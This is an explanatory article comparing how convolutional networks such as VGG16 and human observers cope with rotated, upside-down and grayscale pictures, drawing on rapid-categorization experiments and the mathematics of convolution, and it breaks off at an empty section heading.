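# Convolutional networks and human vision on rotated, upside-down and grayscale pictures

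## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

A convolutional network (CNN) is an image classifier, a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a category, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Its layers slide small filters across the picture, and training on large collections of labelled photographs sets the numbers in those filters. Since 2015, the best CNNs have made fewer mistakes than a practised person on the test that researchers used most, which consists of ordinary photographs, nearly all the right way up.

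Jérémie and Perrinet (2023), in *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, used VGG16, a well-known CNN from 2014, to decide whether a photograph contains an animal. Its accuracy was 0.99, but fell to 0.85 when they rotated the photographs at random. On their 1,200 test pictures, that meant about 180 errors instead of about a dozen, although rotating a picture doesn't change whether it contains an animal. People who glimpse a picture for a few hundredths of a second lose very little accuracy when it is tilted or upside down. The puzzle is why the network loses so much more, and whether training can repair this.

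### How a convolutional network classifies a picture

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), at Oxford, introduced VGG16 in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. Its input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and so has 27 weights, one for each number in the patch. The network multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

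Suppose a filter has positive weights in its left column, zeros in the middle and matching negative weights on the right. The sum is large wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right, and close to zero on a plain wall. The grid of these sums, called a feature map, shows where in the picture that edge occurs. VGG16 has 64 filters in its first layer, which produce 64 feature maps. The filters of the second layer then slide over these maps. Two such layers together respond to patches of 5 × 5 pixels, and three respond to patches of 7 × 7. As the patches grow, the patterns the filters respond to become more complex.

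After each block of layers, a pooling step divides each feature map into 2 × 2 squares and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the map's width and height. Five rounds of pooling reduce 224 × 224 to 7 × 7. Three final layers, in which every unit connects to every value of the previous layer, turn the result into 1,000 scores, one per label. The soft-max function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The sixteen in the network's name refers to its thirteen convolutional layers and three final ones, which together have 138 million weights.

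The weights come from training on labelled pictures. For N pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, training looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, small:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. Simonyan and Zisserman adjusted every weight 370,000 times, each time in the direction that lowered the loss on a batch of 256 pictures. The loss is computed only on the training distribution, meaning the kinds of pictures in the training set and their frequencies. A kind of picture that never occurs there adds nothing to the loss, however badly the network would classify it. Simonyan and Zisserman widened the distribution a little by randomly mirroring pictures left to right and shifting their colours,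 but they did not rotate any or turn any upside down.

The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted under some 21,800 concepts from WordNet, an English dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part used in an annual contest. That part has 1,000 labels and 1,281,167 training pictures, with more than a thousand pictures for most labels. The labels never overlap, and many are narrow. They include 120 breeds of dog, but not "dog" or "animal".

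Jérémie and Perrinet therefore added up the probabilities of every label that falls under "animal" in WordNet and counted a total above 0.5 as a yes. VGG16 needed no retraining for this. They also drew their test photographs from ImageNet, so VGG16 may have trained on some of them, and the 0.99 may overstate its performance somewhat.

### What the alterations do to a picture

Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with x running to the right and y upwards. In-plane rotation by an angle θ moves the pixel at (x, y) to

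(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

Rotating a picture in its own plane is like spinning a printed photograph on a table. It differs from turning the object in depth, which would bring a new side into view. Inversion is rotation by 180 degrees, which moves a pixel at (x, y), measured from the picture's center, to (−x, −y). A vertical flip swaps top and bottom and moves the pixel to (x, −y), while a horizontal flip swaps left and right and moves it to (−x, y). An inversion is therefore the same as both flips applied in either order. For example, the letter b becomes q by inversion, p by a vertical flip and d by a horizontal flip.

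The difference between inverting a picture and flipping it vertically matters because experiments don't all use the same operation. For VGG16, Jérémie and Perrinet report an accuracy of 0.96 on vertically flipped pictures and 0.99 on horizontally flipped ones. If a classifier's answers never changed under a horizontal flip, it would give the same results on inverted and vertically flipped pictures, because these are mirror images of each other. VGG16 was trained partly on mirrored pictures and probably comes close to this. Its 0.96 is therefore a reasonable guess at its accuracy on inverted photographs, but its answers on upside-down pictures could still change under a horizontal flip, even if its average accuracy on upright ones does not.

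A square picture turned by an oblique angle, such as 30 degrees, no longer fits its frame, so software has to crop or fill the corners and estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. These side effects may account for some of the loss of accuracy at such angles. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) avoids them by using only 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

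Grayscale conversion leaves every pixel in its place and replaces its color with its brightness, normally a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values. Outlines, shading and most texture remain. Hue and saturation are lost, so a red patch and a green patch of equal brightness become the same gray.

Two words describe how a system can respond to such changes. Write T for the alteration, x for the picture and f for the system. Invariance means that the output stays the same:

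f(T(x)) = f(x)

Equivariance means that the output changes in a predictable, matching way, which is written here as T′:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, at least away from the borders. If a lion moves ten pixels to the right in the picture, its traces in the feature map also move ten pixels to the right. For the final answer, "animal" or "no animal", the useful property is invariance, meaning the answer stays the same when the picture is altered. Invariance to inversion is useful for recognizing lions, but a digit reader with perfect invariance to inversion could not tell a 6 from a 9. An invariant classifier has the same accuracy before and after the alteration. Equal accuracy does not prove invariance, though, because a network can misclassify some pictures it had right and correctly classify equally many it had wrong.

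### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that blind guessing would achieve. Half of Jérémie and Perrinet's pictures contained an animal, so a coin toss would score 50%. If nine in ten pictures had contained no animal, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. With 1,000 equally frequent labels, chance is 0.1%.

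How serious a drop in accuracy is depends on both the chance level and the starting accuracy. As a rough model, suppose a classifier either recognises a picture or answers at random. On a yes/no question, about half of the random answers are right, so an accuracy of 0.99 means random answers on 2% of the pictures, and 0.85 means random answers on 30%. With 1,000 labels, random answers are almost never right, so the same fall would mean that the share of unrecognised pictures rose from 1% to 15%. The 14 points that VGG16 lost on the animal question are therefore about twice as serious as 14 points lost on the full list of labels.

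Starting accuracy matters most when the comparison includes people, because people who see a picture only briefly start lower. On a yes/no question, where chance is 0.50, a person who scores 0.80 can lose 30 points before reaching chance, while VGG16 at 0.99 can lose 49. Reporting only that both lost five points would be rather misleading, because that loss is a sixth of the person's margin above chance and about a tenth of VGG16's.

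### What a fair comparison needs

The best-known comparison of people and networks, from the ImageNet contest, shows what can go wrong. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The human error rate set beside these numbers, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this person practise on 500 pictures and then label 1,500 more at about a minute each, with 13 example photographs next to every label. A second person, who practised on 100 pictures, had an error rate of 12.0%, and almost half of those mistakes came from failing to spot the right label in the list.

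*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, which was, to its authors' knowledge, the first published network result below the human figure. It cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. That caution was justified, because the test measured memory for breeds as well as eyesight: 37% of the first person's mistakes concerned fine distinctions such as breeds of dog. The network compared with that person also had weaknesses, including rotated pictures and pictures with colour filters. Russakovsky and colleagues expected in 2014 that these weaknesses would be relatively easy to remove.

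People and networks should choose from the same answers about the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess had a 6.25% chance of being right. Human observers clicked on one of the 16. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet labels within each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer, so telling a whippet from a greyhound gave no advantage. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the resulting set of nearly 83,000 human answers to compare which categories people and networks confuse.

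Viewing time is harder to match, because a network like VGG16 has none. It runs its layers once, from first to last. A person who keeps looking can move their eyes, and later stages of the visual system can send signals back to earlier ones. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a mask, a patch of visual noise that limits such feedback as far as an experiment can. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) used stricter timing in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*. Their 24 observers saw a gray picture for 20 milliseconds, a blank screen for 30 and a mask for 80, and then pressed a key for "animal" or "no animal", a form of the standard laboratory task called ultrafast categorization. They were right about 80% of the time, only about five percentage points lower than without a mask.

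The 80% that people scored in the study by Serre and colleagues is often cited as "human performance" without its conditions. The pictures were gray and upright, and each was followed by a mask. Jérémie and Perrinet call VGG16's score of 0.85 on rotated photographs "on par with human performance", but the network was classifying different pictures. On the pictures that Serre and colleagues used, it scored 0.95. The 0.85 therefore doesn't show that people and the network cope equally well with rotation. Testing that would require both to classify the same pictures, upright and rotated.

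Experimenters cannot remove every difference between people and networks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that people come to an experiment with a lifetime of visual experience. They also repeated an earlier experiment that had found a difference between people and networks in object recognition. When they made the conditions more equal, they did not find the same difference.

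Equal scores can also mislead. Funke and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, another CNN, to tell closed outlines from open ones in drawings of black lines on gray. It scored 99.95%, while people scored 88%. With some other line colours the network fell almost to chance, but people shown white lines scored about 91%. The network evidently relied on details of the drawings that people didn't need.

A comparison also has to check which pictures each side gets wrong, because two observers who are each right on 90 pictures out of 100 may miss the same ten or have no mistakes in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still both be right or both be wrong on about 82 pictures, because both are usually right. Error consistency measures agreement beyond this expected amount. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that it cannot be high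 when the two accuracies are far apart, and that it varies a good deal from sample to sample. A low value between a person at 80% and a network at 99% may reflect little more than the 19-point difference in accuracy.

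## How well do people recognise turned and colourless pictures?

When people glimpse a photograph and decide whether it contains an animal, they are one to three percentage points less accurate if the photograph is upside down or gray. Accuracy drops more on harder tasks, such as identifying a face. Most of the evidence on the animal task comes from one group in Toulouse, which studied ultrafast categorization for about a decade.

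### A decision in a fraction of a second

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot used the task in 1996. Their observers briefly saw photographs of natural scenes that were new to them, and responded only if they saw an animal. *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues* (Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe, 2000) reports that the observers were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. It also reports that brain activity recorded from the scalp differed between pictures with and without animals from 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

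In those 150 milliseconds, signals from the eye have to reach the primary visual cortex at the back of the head and then pass through several more areas to the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex things such as faces. In monkeys, these neurons start to respond only after 80 to 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back to earlier areas and up again. Thorpe and his colleagues concluded that the brain does this task essentially in a single forward pass. VGG16 also works in a single pass, so the task is a natural one for comparing people with CNNs.

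The effects of practice provide some further support. Delorme and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys on the same kind of task. The monkeys were more accurate on pictures they had seen many times, but hardly any faster. If their brains had been sending signals round several loops, practice might have let them skip some and respond faster. However, Serre and colleagues point out that short response times do not rule out loops within a single area.

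### Upside-down pictures

In *Is it an animal?*, Rousselet, Macé and Fabre-Thorpe (2003) showed 24 adults 1,536 photographs for about 23 milliseconds each. In half of the blocks, people lifted a finger if the picture contained an animal, and in the other half, if it contained a human face. Half of the pictures in every block contained the target, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Half of the pictures were upside down, and the order was random, so nobody could prepare for one orientation. Each person saw each picture once, with half the people seeing it upright and half seeing it upside down. A difference in accuracy between the two orientations therefore cannot come from one set of pictures being easier.

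In a second experiment, 24 people, nine of whom had taken part in the first, looked for animal faces or human faces in close-ups. The pictures without a target included dolls, statues and flowers, and many contained a head-like shape.

| Question | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, inverted | Mean reaction time, upright | Mean reaction time, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, at any distance | 96.3% | 94.8% | 382 ms | 395 ms |
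| Human face, at any distance | 96.4% | 94.7% | 382 ms | 405 ms |
| Animal face, close-up | 97.9% | 96.9% | 392 ms | 402 ms |
| Human face, close-up | 97.7% | 97.2% | 382 ms | 396 ms |

On the animal question in the first experiment, inversion lowered people's accuracy by 1.5 points, about 3% of their 46.3-point margin above chance. By the same measure, VGG16 lost about 6% on upside-down photographs, falling from 0.99 to roughly 0.96. The comparison is rough because the photographs were different, but it suggests that inversion affects VGG16 only moderately more than it affects people.

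Turning the pictures upside down lowered overall accuracy only slightly, but the kind of mistake that became more common depended on what people were looking for. When they looked for animals, they found nearly all of the inverted ones (97.9%, against 98.7% upright), but they wrongly reported an animal in 8.3% of the inverted pictures without one, up from 6.1% for upright pictures. When they looked for human faces, they made no more false reports on inverted pictures, but they missed 6.1% of the faces, up from 2.5%. Rousselet and colleagues suggest that people look for something more specific when they search for a face. "Animal" covers fish, birds and reptiles as well as mammals, so more things can be mistaken for one.

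The reaction times suggest that people can recognise an inverted picture without first turning it upright in their minds. In the first experiment, correct responses began to clearly outnumber wrong ones at 260 milliseconds for both upright and inverted pictures, and this held for animals and for faces. Inversion slowed only the later responses. If people had to turn the picture first, even their fastest responses should have come later.

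Rousselet and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. People see most animals upright, so more of their neurons come to respond to upright animals than to inverted ones. Both groups of neurons start to respond at the same time, but the smaller group takes slightly longer to produce enough activity to trigger a decision. This is a hypothesis, since they did not record from neurons. If it is right, the orientations people usually see affect their recognition, but much less than the orientations in training images affect a network's.

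When the researchers pooled everyone's responses to the close-ups, inversion delayed the earliest ones to human faces by 20 milliseconds, while animal faces showed no such delay. This fits less well with the other results, but the averages of the individual observers did not confirm the difference: the delays were 9 milliseconds for human faces and 7 for animal faces.

### Sixteen orientations

Inversion is a lenient test in one way, because horizontal and vertical edges keep their orientation after half a turn. Someone could therefore tell animals from other things by how many edges run in each direction, without recognising any shape, and do equally well on upside-down pictures.

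Guyonneau, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Animals roll around the clock*, ruled this out by using 16 orientations. They flashed two natural scenes at once, one on the left and one on the right, and asked people to move their eyes to the side with the animal. Reaction times were similar at all orientations, and accuracy was "remarkably stable".

Turning a picture to an oblique angle slants the horizontal edges of the ground and the vertical edges of trees, which changes the overall mix of edge directions. A person who relied on that mix would have made many more mistakes. The researchers suggest that people use local combinations of features that indicate an animal. One might be an eye next to a muzzle, since the two stay side by side however the picture is turned.

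People and VGG16 differ most at these in-between angles, even if cropping accounts for part of the network's 14-point loss on randomly rotated photographs.

### Pictures without colour

Delorme and colleagues tested how much people rely on colour by asking ten people whether photographs contained an animal and ten people whether photographs contained food. Seven people did both tasks. Each group saw 400 new photographs for 32 milliseconds each. Half were gray, and the researchers mixed gray and colour photographs at random so that nobody could switch to a special strategy for the gray ones.

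Accuracy on the animal question was 95.7% in colour and 93.0% in gray. On the food question it was 90.7% in colour and 89.0% in gray. The drop on the animal question was statistically significant, mainly because of two of the ten observers. The drop on the food question was small enough to be chance.

The separate figures for food suggest that colour matters more for food than for animals, although overall accuracy gives the opposite impression. Without colour, the share of food pictures that people recognised fell by 5.9 points. False reports of food also fell, by 2.6 points, which offset about half of the loss in overall accuracy. People took about 15 milliseconds longer to respond to gray food, but they were not significantly slower with gray animals.

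The difference makes sense, because colour is a better clue to food than to animals. When the researchers averaged all the food pictures, the result was yellowish to orange. Animals come in many colours, few of which reliably indicate an animal. A question about food is therefore a better test of whether someone can recognise things without colour.

The loss in recognising food also varied between observers, from 1 point to 14. In both tasks, slower observers gained more from colour, and the fastest did about equally well without it. Delorme and colleagues connect this with two routes from the eye to the cortex. One carries coarse information about brightness and is nearly colour-blind. The other carries colour and fine detail, and its signals arrive about 20 milliseconds later. Fast decisions could rely on the first route alone. The earliest responses fit this idea, since removing colour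 did not delay them, but the correlation between speed and benefit from colour is weak evidence because it comes from only ten people.

Accuracy on gray pictures also depends on what else people see in the same session. Macé, Thorpe and Fabre-Thorpe (2005), in *Rapid categorization of achromatic natural scenes*, showed 24 people only gray photographs, for 28 milliseconds each. Seven out of eight had reduced contrast, meaning smaller differences between light and dark. On photographs with normal contrast, people scored 88.1%, about five percentage points lower than in the earlier study.

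They did not miss many more animals. They found about 96% of them but also reported an animal in about 19% of the pictures without one. The researchers had asked them to respond to about half of the pictures at every level of contrast, and people responded too often when the contrast was high. The lower score may therefore be due more to the mix of pictures and the instructions than to the missing colour.

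Reducing contrast lowered accuracy far more than removing colour did. Accuracy fell to about 81% when Macé and colleagues divided the contrast by four, and to 72% when they divided it by eight.

### Why one benchmark is only 80%

People scored 80% in the study by Serre and colleagues, about 16 points below the 96.3% for upright animals in the study by Rousselet and colleagues. The most likely reason is the mask that Serre and colleagues showed after each picture, following a gap of 30 milliseconds.

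Serre and colleagues tested this with 21 other observers by varying the gap between picture and mask. People detected 59% of the animals when the mask followed immediately, 79% with a gap of 30 milliseconds, 86% with a gap of 60, and 91% without a mask. In every condition, they also reported an animal in 14 to 16% of the pictures that had none. These figures imply an accuracy of about 82% with the 30-millisecond gap and 88% to 89% without a mask. The mask therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points, though Serre and colleagues estimated about five.

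That leaves roughly ten points for other causes. All of the pictures were gray, and they were about a third as wide in the observers' field of view as those of Rousselet and colleagues. A quarter of the animal pictures showed small or distant animals, often hard to make out against the background. The researchers had matched the pictures without animals for distance, so people could not treat a close-up as a sign of an animal. The score of 88% to 89% without a mask is close to the 88.1% that Macé and colleagues found for gray pictures.

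Earlier recordings from neurons support using a mask to limit feedback. They showed that a mask leaves the first part of the neurons' response almost intact and cuts off the later part, which includes signals from higher areas. Serre and colleagues estimate that these signals begin to matter about 40 to 60 milliseconds after the first response. The mask appeared 50 milliseconds after the picture, so people had to rely mostly on the forward pass.

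Fourteen other people did the masked task with pictures that were upright, turned by 90 degrees or upside down. They did well on both rotations, except when the animals were far away and scenery filled most of the picture. People can therefore tolerate rotation even when a mask limits feedback.

Serre and colleagues also tested a computer model that, like VGG16, passes signals forward through layers of filters. It scored 82% on upright pictures and was about as robust to rotation as people were, although it had not trained on rotated pictures. They suggest that a patch of a rotated animal still looks more like a patch of an upright animal than like anything else. The model's robustness makes it unlikely that networks struggle with rotation simply because they work in a single forward pass.

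### Harder questions

The tasks in all of these experiments were broad. Rousselet and colleagues' observers only had to notice a human face, not recognise whose it was. Yin showed in 1969 that inversion makes a particular face much harder to recognise. Inversion also usually affects faces more than other objects.

A common explanation for why upside-down faces are hard to recognise is that all faces have the same parts in the same order. People therefore tell faces apart partly by how the parts are arranged, which they judge well only when a face is upright. Some researchers conclude that the brain has a special mechanism for faces. Rousselet and colleagues doubt this, citing studies in which experts at telling apart members of another category had the same trouble with inverted pictures. On this view, inversion does the most harm when people make fine distinctions learned from upright examples.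 That would explain why people can easily detect an upside-down face but struggle to say whose it is.

Naming objects is also harder than saying whether a picture contains an animal. Jolicoeur found in 1985 that people take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright. One theory is that they mentally rotate the object until it matches what they remember. The delays that Rousselet and colleagues measured, mostly between 10 and 25 milliseconds, leave very little time for this. People seem to need mental rotation only for more specific questions, if at all.

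A network that chooses among ImageNet's labels has to tell breeds of dog apart, which is closer to recognising a particular face than to spotting an animal. If the network loses far more accuracy on rotated pictures than people do when spotting animals, part of the difference may come from its harder task. In a fair test, people would name the breeds of dogs in upside-down pictures.

### When brain signals become tolerant of rotation

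Reaction times show when people respond, but not when their brains have worked out what a rotated object is. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026) studied this timing by using 128 electrodes to record electrical activity from the scalps of 16 people. The participants saw 60 objects, each in eight orientations 45 degrees apart. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, at a rate of either five or twenty pictures a second.

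The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the brain signals which of the 60 objects a person was seeing. Random guessing would be right 1.67% of the time. In one analysis, they trained and tested it on signals from the same orientation. In the other, they trained it on seven orientations and tested it on the eighth, which can work only if the signals for an object have something in common across orientations.

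When pictures were shown at five a second, the classifier did clearly better than chance from about 84 milliseconds after a picture appeared if the orientation was the same, and from about 92 milliseconds if it was new. Its results were best at about 116 milliseconds for the same orientation and about 192 milliseconds for a new one. So some information that carries over between orientations is there almost from the start, but it is strongest about 75 milliseconds after the same-orientation peak.

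The brain may even represent the object differently at the two peaks. When Moerel and colleagues trained the classifier on signals from around the first peak, it did not work on signals from around the second.

At twenty pictures a second, each picture interrupts the processing of the previous one after 50 milliseconds. The classifier could still recognise objects in a new orientation from about 112 milliseconds, but less accurately and with no obvious late peak. Perhaps the forward pass provides some tolerance of rotation and feedback strengthens it. VGG16 has no feedback, which could explain part of its difficulty. But the faster rate also made the classifier worse when the orientation stayed the same, so the interruption affected more than the tolerance of rotation.

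The experiment also did not test whether people recognised the objects, because their task was to watch a small target in the middle of the screen and press a button when it changed. The signals were most alike across orientations at the late peak, but people may be able to make a quick decision before then. In the masked task of Serre and colleagues, people coped well with rotation even though the mask appeared after only 50 milliseconds.

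### What counts as human-like

People make slightly more mistakes on altered pictures, and some of those mistakes are of a different kind, so a network can be as robust as people without perfect invariance. When observers judged whether a photograph contained an animal, inversion reduced their margin above chance by about 3% in the study by Rousselet and colleagues, and removing colour reduced it by about 6% in the study by Delorme and colleagues. A network with an accuracy of 0.99 on unaltered photographs would match these losses by scoring about 0.97 on inverted ones and 0.96 on gray ones. These targets apply only to broad questions and brief glimpses. For naming breeds or recognising faces, a network could lose considerably more and still be as robust as a person.

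## Why does turning a picture mislead a convolutional network?

A CNN applies each filter at every position in the picture, but at only one orientation. If a lion moves across the picture, the same filters respond to its features in the new place. But when the picture is turned on its side, those features no longer match the same filters, and the network can recognise the lion only if other filters happen to match. Training on mostly upright photographs does little to produce such filters.

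### One filter by hand

A Sobel filter with the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1) responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. When it covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels whose right column is 1 (bright) and whose other pixels are 0 (dark), only the right column adds to the sum, which is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Turning the patch 90 degrees anticlockwise makes the bright column the top row. The sum is then −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, the same as on a blank wall, so the filter doesn't detect the edge even though it is as sharp as before.

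| Anticlockwise turn of the patch | Bright pixels | Sum | Output after negative sums become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | right column | 4 | 4 |
| 90° | top row | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | left column | −4 | 0 |
| 270° | bottom row | 0 | 0 |

The response weakens gradually between these angles. If brightness rises evenly in one direction, the filter's sum is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the horizontal. A tilt of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the response, and a tilt of 60 degrees leaves half. A small tilt therefore reduces a single edge filter's response only slightly.

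A second filter can detect the turned edge. Turning the Sobel filter by 90 degrees anticlockwise gives the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1), and this new filter produces 4 on the turned patch. A network with both filters detects the edge in either orientation, but the response appears in a different feature map for each.

### Shifts and rotations compared

The same thing holds for whole pictures and for any filter. Write g(v) for the brightness of the picture at position v, and w(d) for the filter's weight at displacement d from its centre. The filter's response at position u is then

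(g ⋆ w)(u) = Σ g(v) w(v − u),

where the sum runs over all positions v. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, work out how this response changes when the picture shifts or rotates.

Shifting the picture by t puts the brightness g(v − t) at position v. With z = v − t, the response becomes

Σ g(v − t) w(v − u) = Σ g(z) w(z − (u − t)) = (g ⋆ w)(u − t).

Shifting a picture by t and then filtering it gives the same feature map as filtering it first and then shifting the result by t, so the two operations commute.

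For a rotation R about the centre of the picture, write R⁻¹ for the same rotation in the opposite direction. The rotated picture has the brightness g(R⁻¹v) at position v. With z = R⁻¹v, the response becomes

Σ g(R⁻¹v) w(v − u) = Σ g(z) w(Rz − u) = Σ g(z) w(R(z − R⁻¹u)).

Now the rotation also appears inside the filter. The weights w(Rd) are those of the original filter turned the opposite way, which we can call R⁻¹w. The result is

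(Rg) ⋆ w = R(g ⋆ R⁻¹w).

Filtering a rotated picture gives the same map as filtering the original picture with the filter rotated the opposite way and then rotating the result the same way as the picture. In the Sobel example, the filter turned clockwise has the rows (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1). On the original patch it gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, the same value that the original filter gives on the turned patch.

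Shifts and rotations affect a filter differently because it compares pixels at fixed displacements from one another. A shift leaves the displacement between two pixels unchanged, whereas a rotation changes its direction. Only filters that look the same after the rotation avoid this problem, for example one that responds to a bright dot on a dark background. But such a filter cannot tell a vertical edge from a horizontal one, so a network could hardly rely on these filters alone.

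### Why turned edge filters are not enough

Cohen and Welling point out that if a network has learned each first-layer filter in all four orientations, its stack of feature maps is equivariant to quarter turns, although no single map is. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, the responses in the map for vertical edges move to the map for horizontal edges, and vice versa.

This exchange also affects the next layer. A second-layer filter that detects a T might have positive weights for a horizontal edge at the top and a vertical edge below it. If the T lies on its side, the first layer still detects both edges, but the vertical one is now beside the horizontal one, and neither is where the filter's weights require it. To detect the sideways T, the network needs another second-layer filter with the edge types exchanged and the positions turned. The same is true of every later layer.

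Small tilts cause more trouble in these later layers than in the first. A tilt of 30 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 52 pixels. In VGG16's last feature maps, each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square of the input, so the head of a large animal can end up more than a cell away from its usual place. The final layers have a separate weight for each cell, and training set those weights for upright animals.

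A network can still cope with turned pictures. The model Serre and colleagues tested handled them about as well as people did, without any training on them. The algebra shows only that sliding filters across a picture doesn't guarantee tolerance of rotation, though it might seem to guarantee tolerance of shifts.

### Shift invariance is also incomplete

The equation for shifts describes a single convolutional layer that keeps every position. VGG16 also has pooling steps, which drop some positions, so the guarantee is weaker for the whole network, even for shifts. For example, suppose two neighbouring cells in a row of a feature map have the value 1 and the rest are 0. If both fall into the same pooling square, the pooled row contains one 1. If the picture then moves by one pixel, the two cells may fall into different squares, and the pooled row contains two 1s.

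VGG16 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, so it is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in every 1,024 shifts.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel, which people cannot notice, and checked whether the top answer from each of several CNNs changed. With ordinary crops, VGG16's answer changed on 5 to 6% of the pictures. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, it changed on 11 to 18%, depending on the trained version. Some other networks came close to 30%.

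Blurring the feature maps before reducing them should help, because it spreads each response over neighbouring cells. Azulay and Weiss found that it helped only partly. On small pictures with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time. They got perfect shift invariance from a CNN that never reduced its feature maps, but this takes far more computation and was practical only for very small pictures.

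Even if the feature maps shift perfectly, the network's answer stays the same only if its final layers also treat every position alike, and VGG16's do not. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested how much this matters by training CNNs on small pictures of objects, clothes or handwritten characters that always appeared at the left edge of a black canvas. They then moved the same pictures elsewhere on the canvas.

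VGG16 performed at chance in the new positions when it started from random weights. Most other networks also did badly, but DenseNet-121, whose layers receive input from all earlier ones, did not. When Biscione and Bowers replaced VGG16's position-specific connections with an average over all positions, its accuracy in new positions rose to 98%. ResNet-50 has the same averaging step as standard but still failed, possibly because of how it skips positions between layers.

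All the networks did better in new positions if they had first trained on ImageNet. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to the random cropping of photographs that is standard in that training, which makes objects appear in many places. Networks that had trained on objects all over the canvas also usually recognised new objects in places where those objects had never appeared. So CNNs partly learn their tolerance of shifts, and they can lose it. One group of networks fell from at least 95% to about 80% after further training on the same objects in a single position.

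### Why training does not fill the gap

A network might learn to tolerate rotation in the same way, but ordinary training includes few rotated examples. If nearly all photographs of fire engines have the wheels at the bottom, a filter that detects wheels along the left side lowers the loss on almost none of them. Training is therefore unlikely to produce that filter or connect it to the label "fire engine".

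Azulay and Weiss make this argument about shifts. They note that a network can reach zero training loss by being invariant only for pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet has many photographs, but they vary less than you might expect because photographers tend to frame similar subjects in similar ways. Almost all pictures labelled "Tibetan terrier", for example, show the dog's face close up and near the centre.

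To test their explanation, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test picture was by its similarity to the ten training pictures most like it. A one-pixel shift changed the answer nearly 30% of the time on the least typical pictures, but almost never on the most typical. Random cropping had taught the networks to tolerate shifts, but mainly in pictures that followed the photographers' habits.

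The situation is worse for rotation, because neither the filters nor the standard training procedure provides for it, and photographers usually hold the camera level. A network can therefore learn to tolerate rotation only from objects that happen to lie at different angles in upright photographs, such as a beetle on a stem. If this explanation is right, rotation should do the least harm to categories that already appear at many angles in the training pictures.

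Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* when they used GoogLeNet, a CNN from the same year as VGG16, to classify ImageNet test pictures rotated by 90 degrees. They counted an answer as correct for a group of labels if it fell anywhere within the group, so mistaking one kind of vehicle for another was not an error for the vehicle group.

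| Group | Change in accuracy after a quarter turn |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | −55% |
| Buildings | −50% |
| Hoofed mammals | −45% |
| Aquatic birds | −39% |
| Invertebrates | −4% |

The researchers found that the training pictures showed vehicles, buildings, hoofed mammals and aquatic birds mostly in one pose, but invertebrates at many angles. The network also recognized rotated balls and flowers, as expected for round objects. It did the same for zebras, which stand upright like other hoofed mammals but have a distinctive texture.

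Invertebrates are the most informative case, since most are not round. Still, the researchers judged the poses by eye and didn't change them, so some other property of invertebrates could explain part of their advantage.

The need to make finer distinctions cannot explain why networks lose more accuracy than people on turned pictures of vehicles, because the network labelled the vehicles as things that are not vehicles at all. For animals, a coarser question does seem to help. If GoogLeNet takes a horse on its side for some other animal, that counts as a mistake for hoofed mammals, but the network would still be correct if asked only whether the picture contains an animal.

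### Right angles and the angles between them

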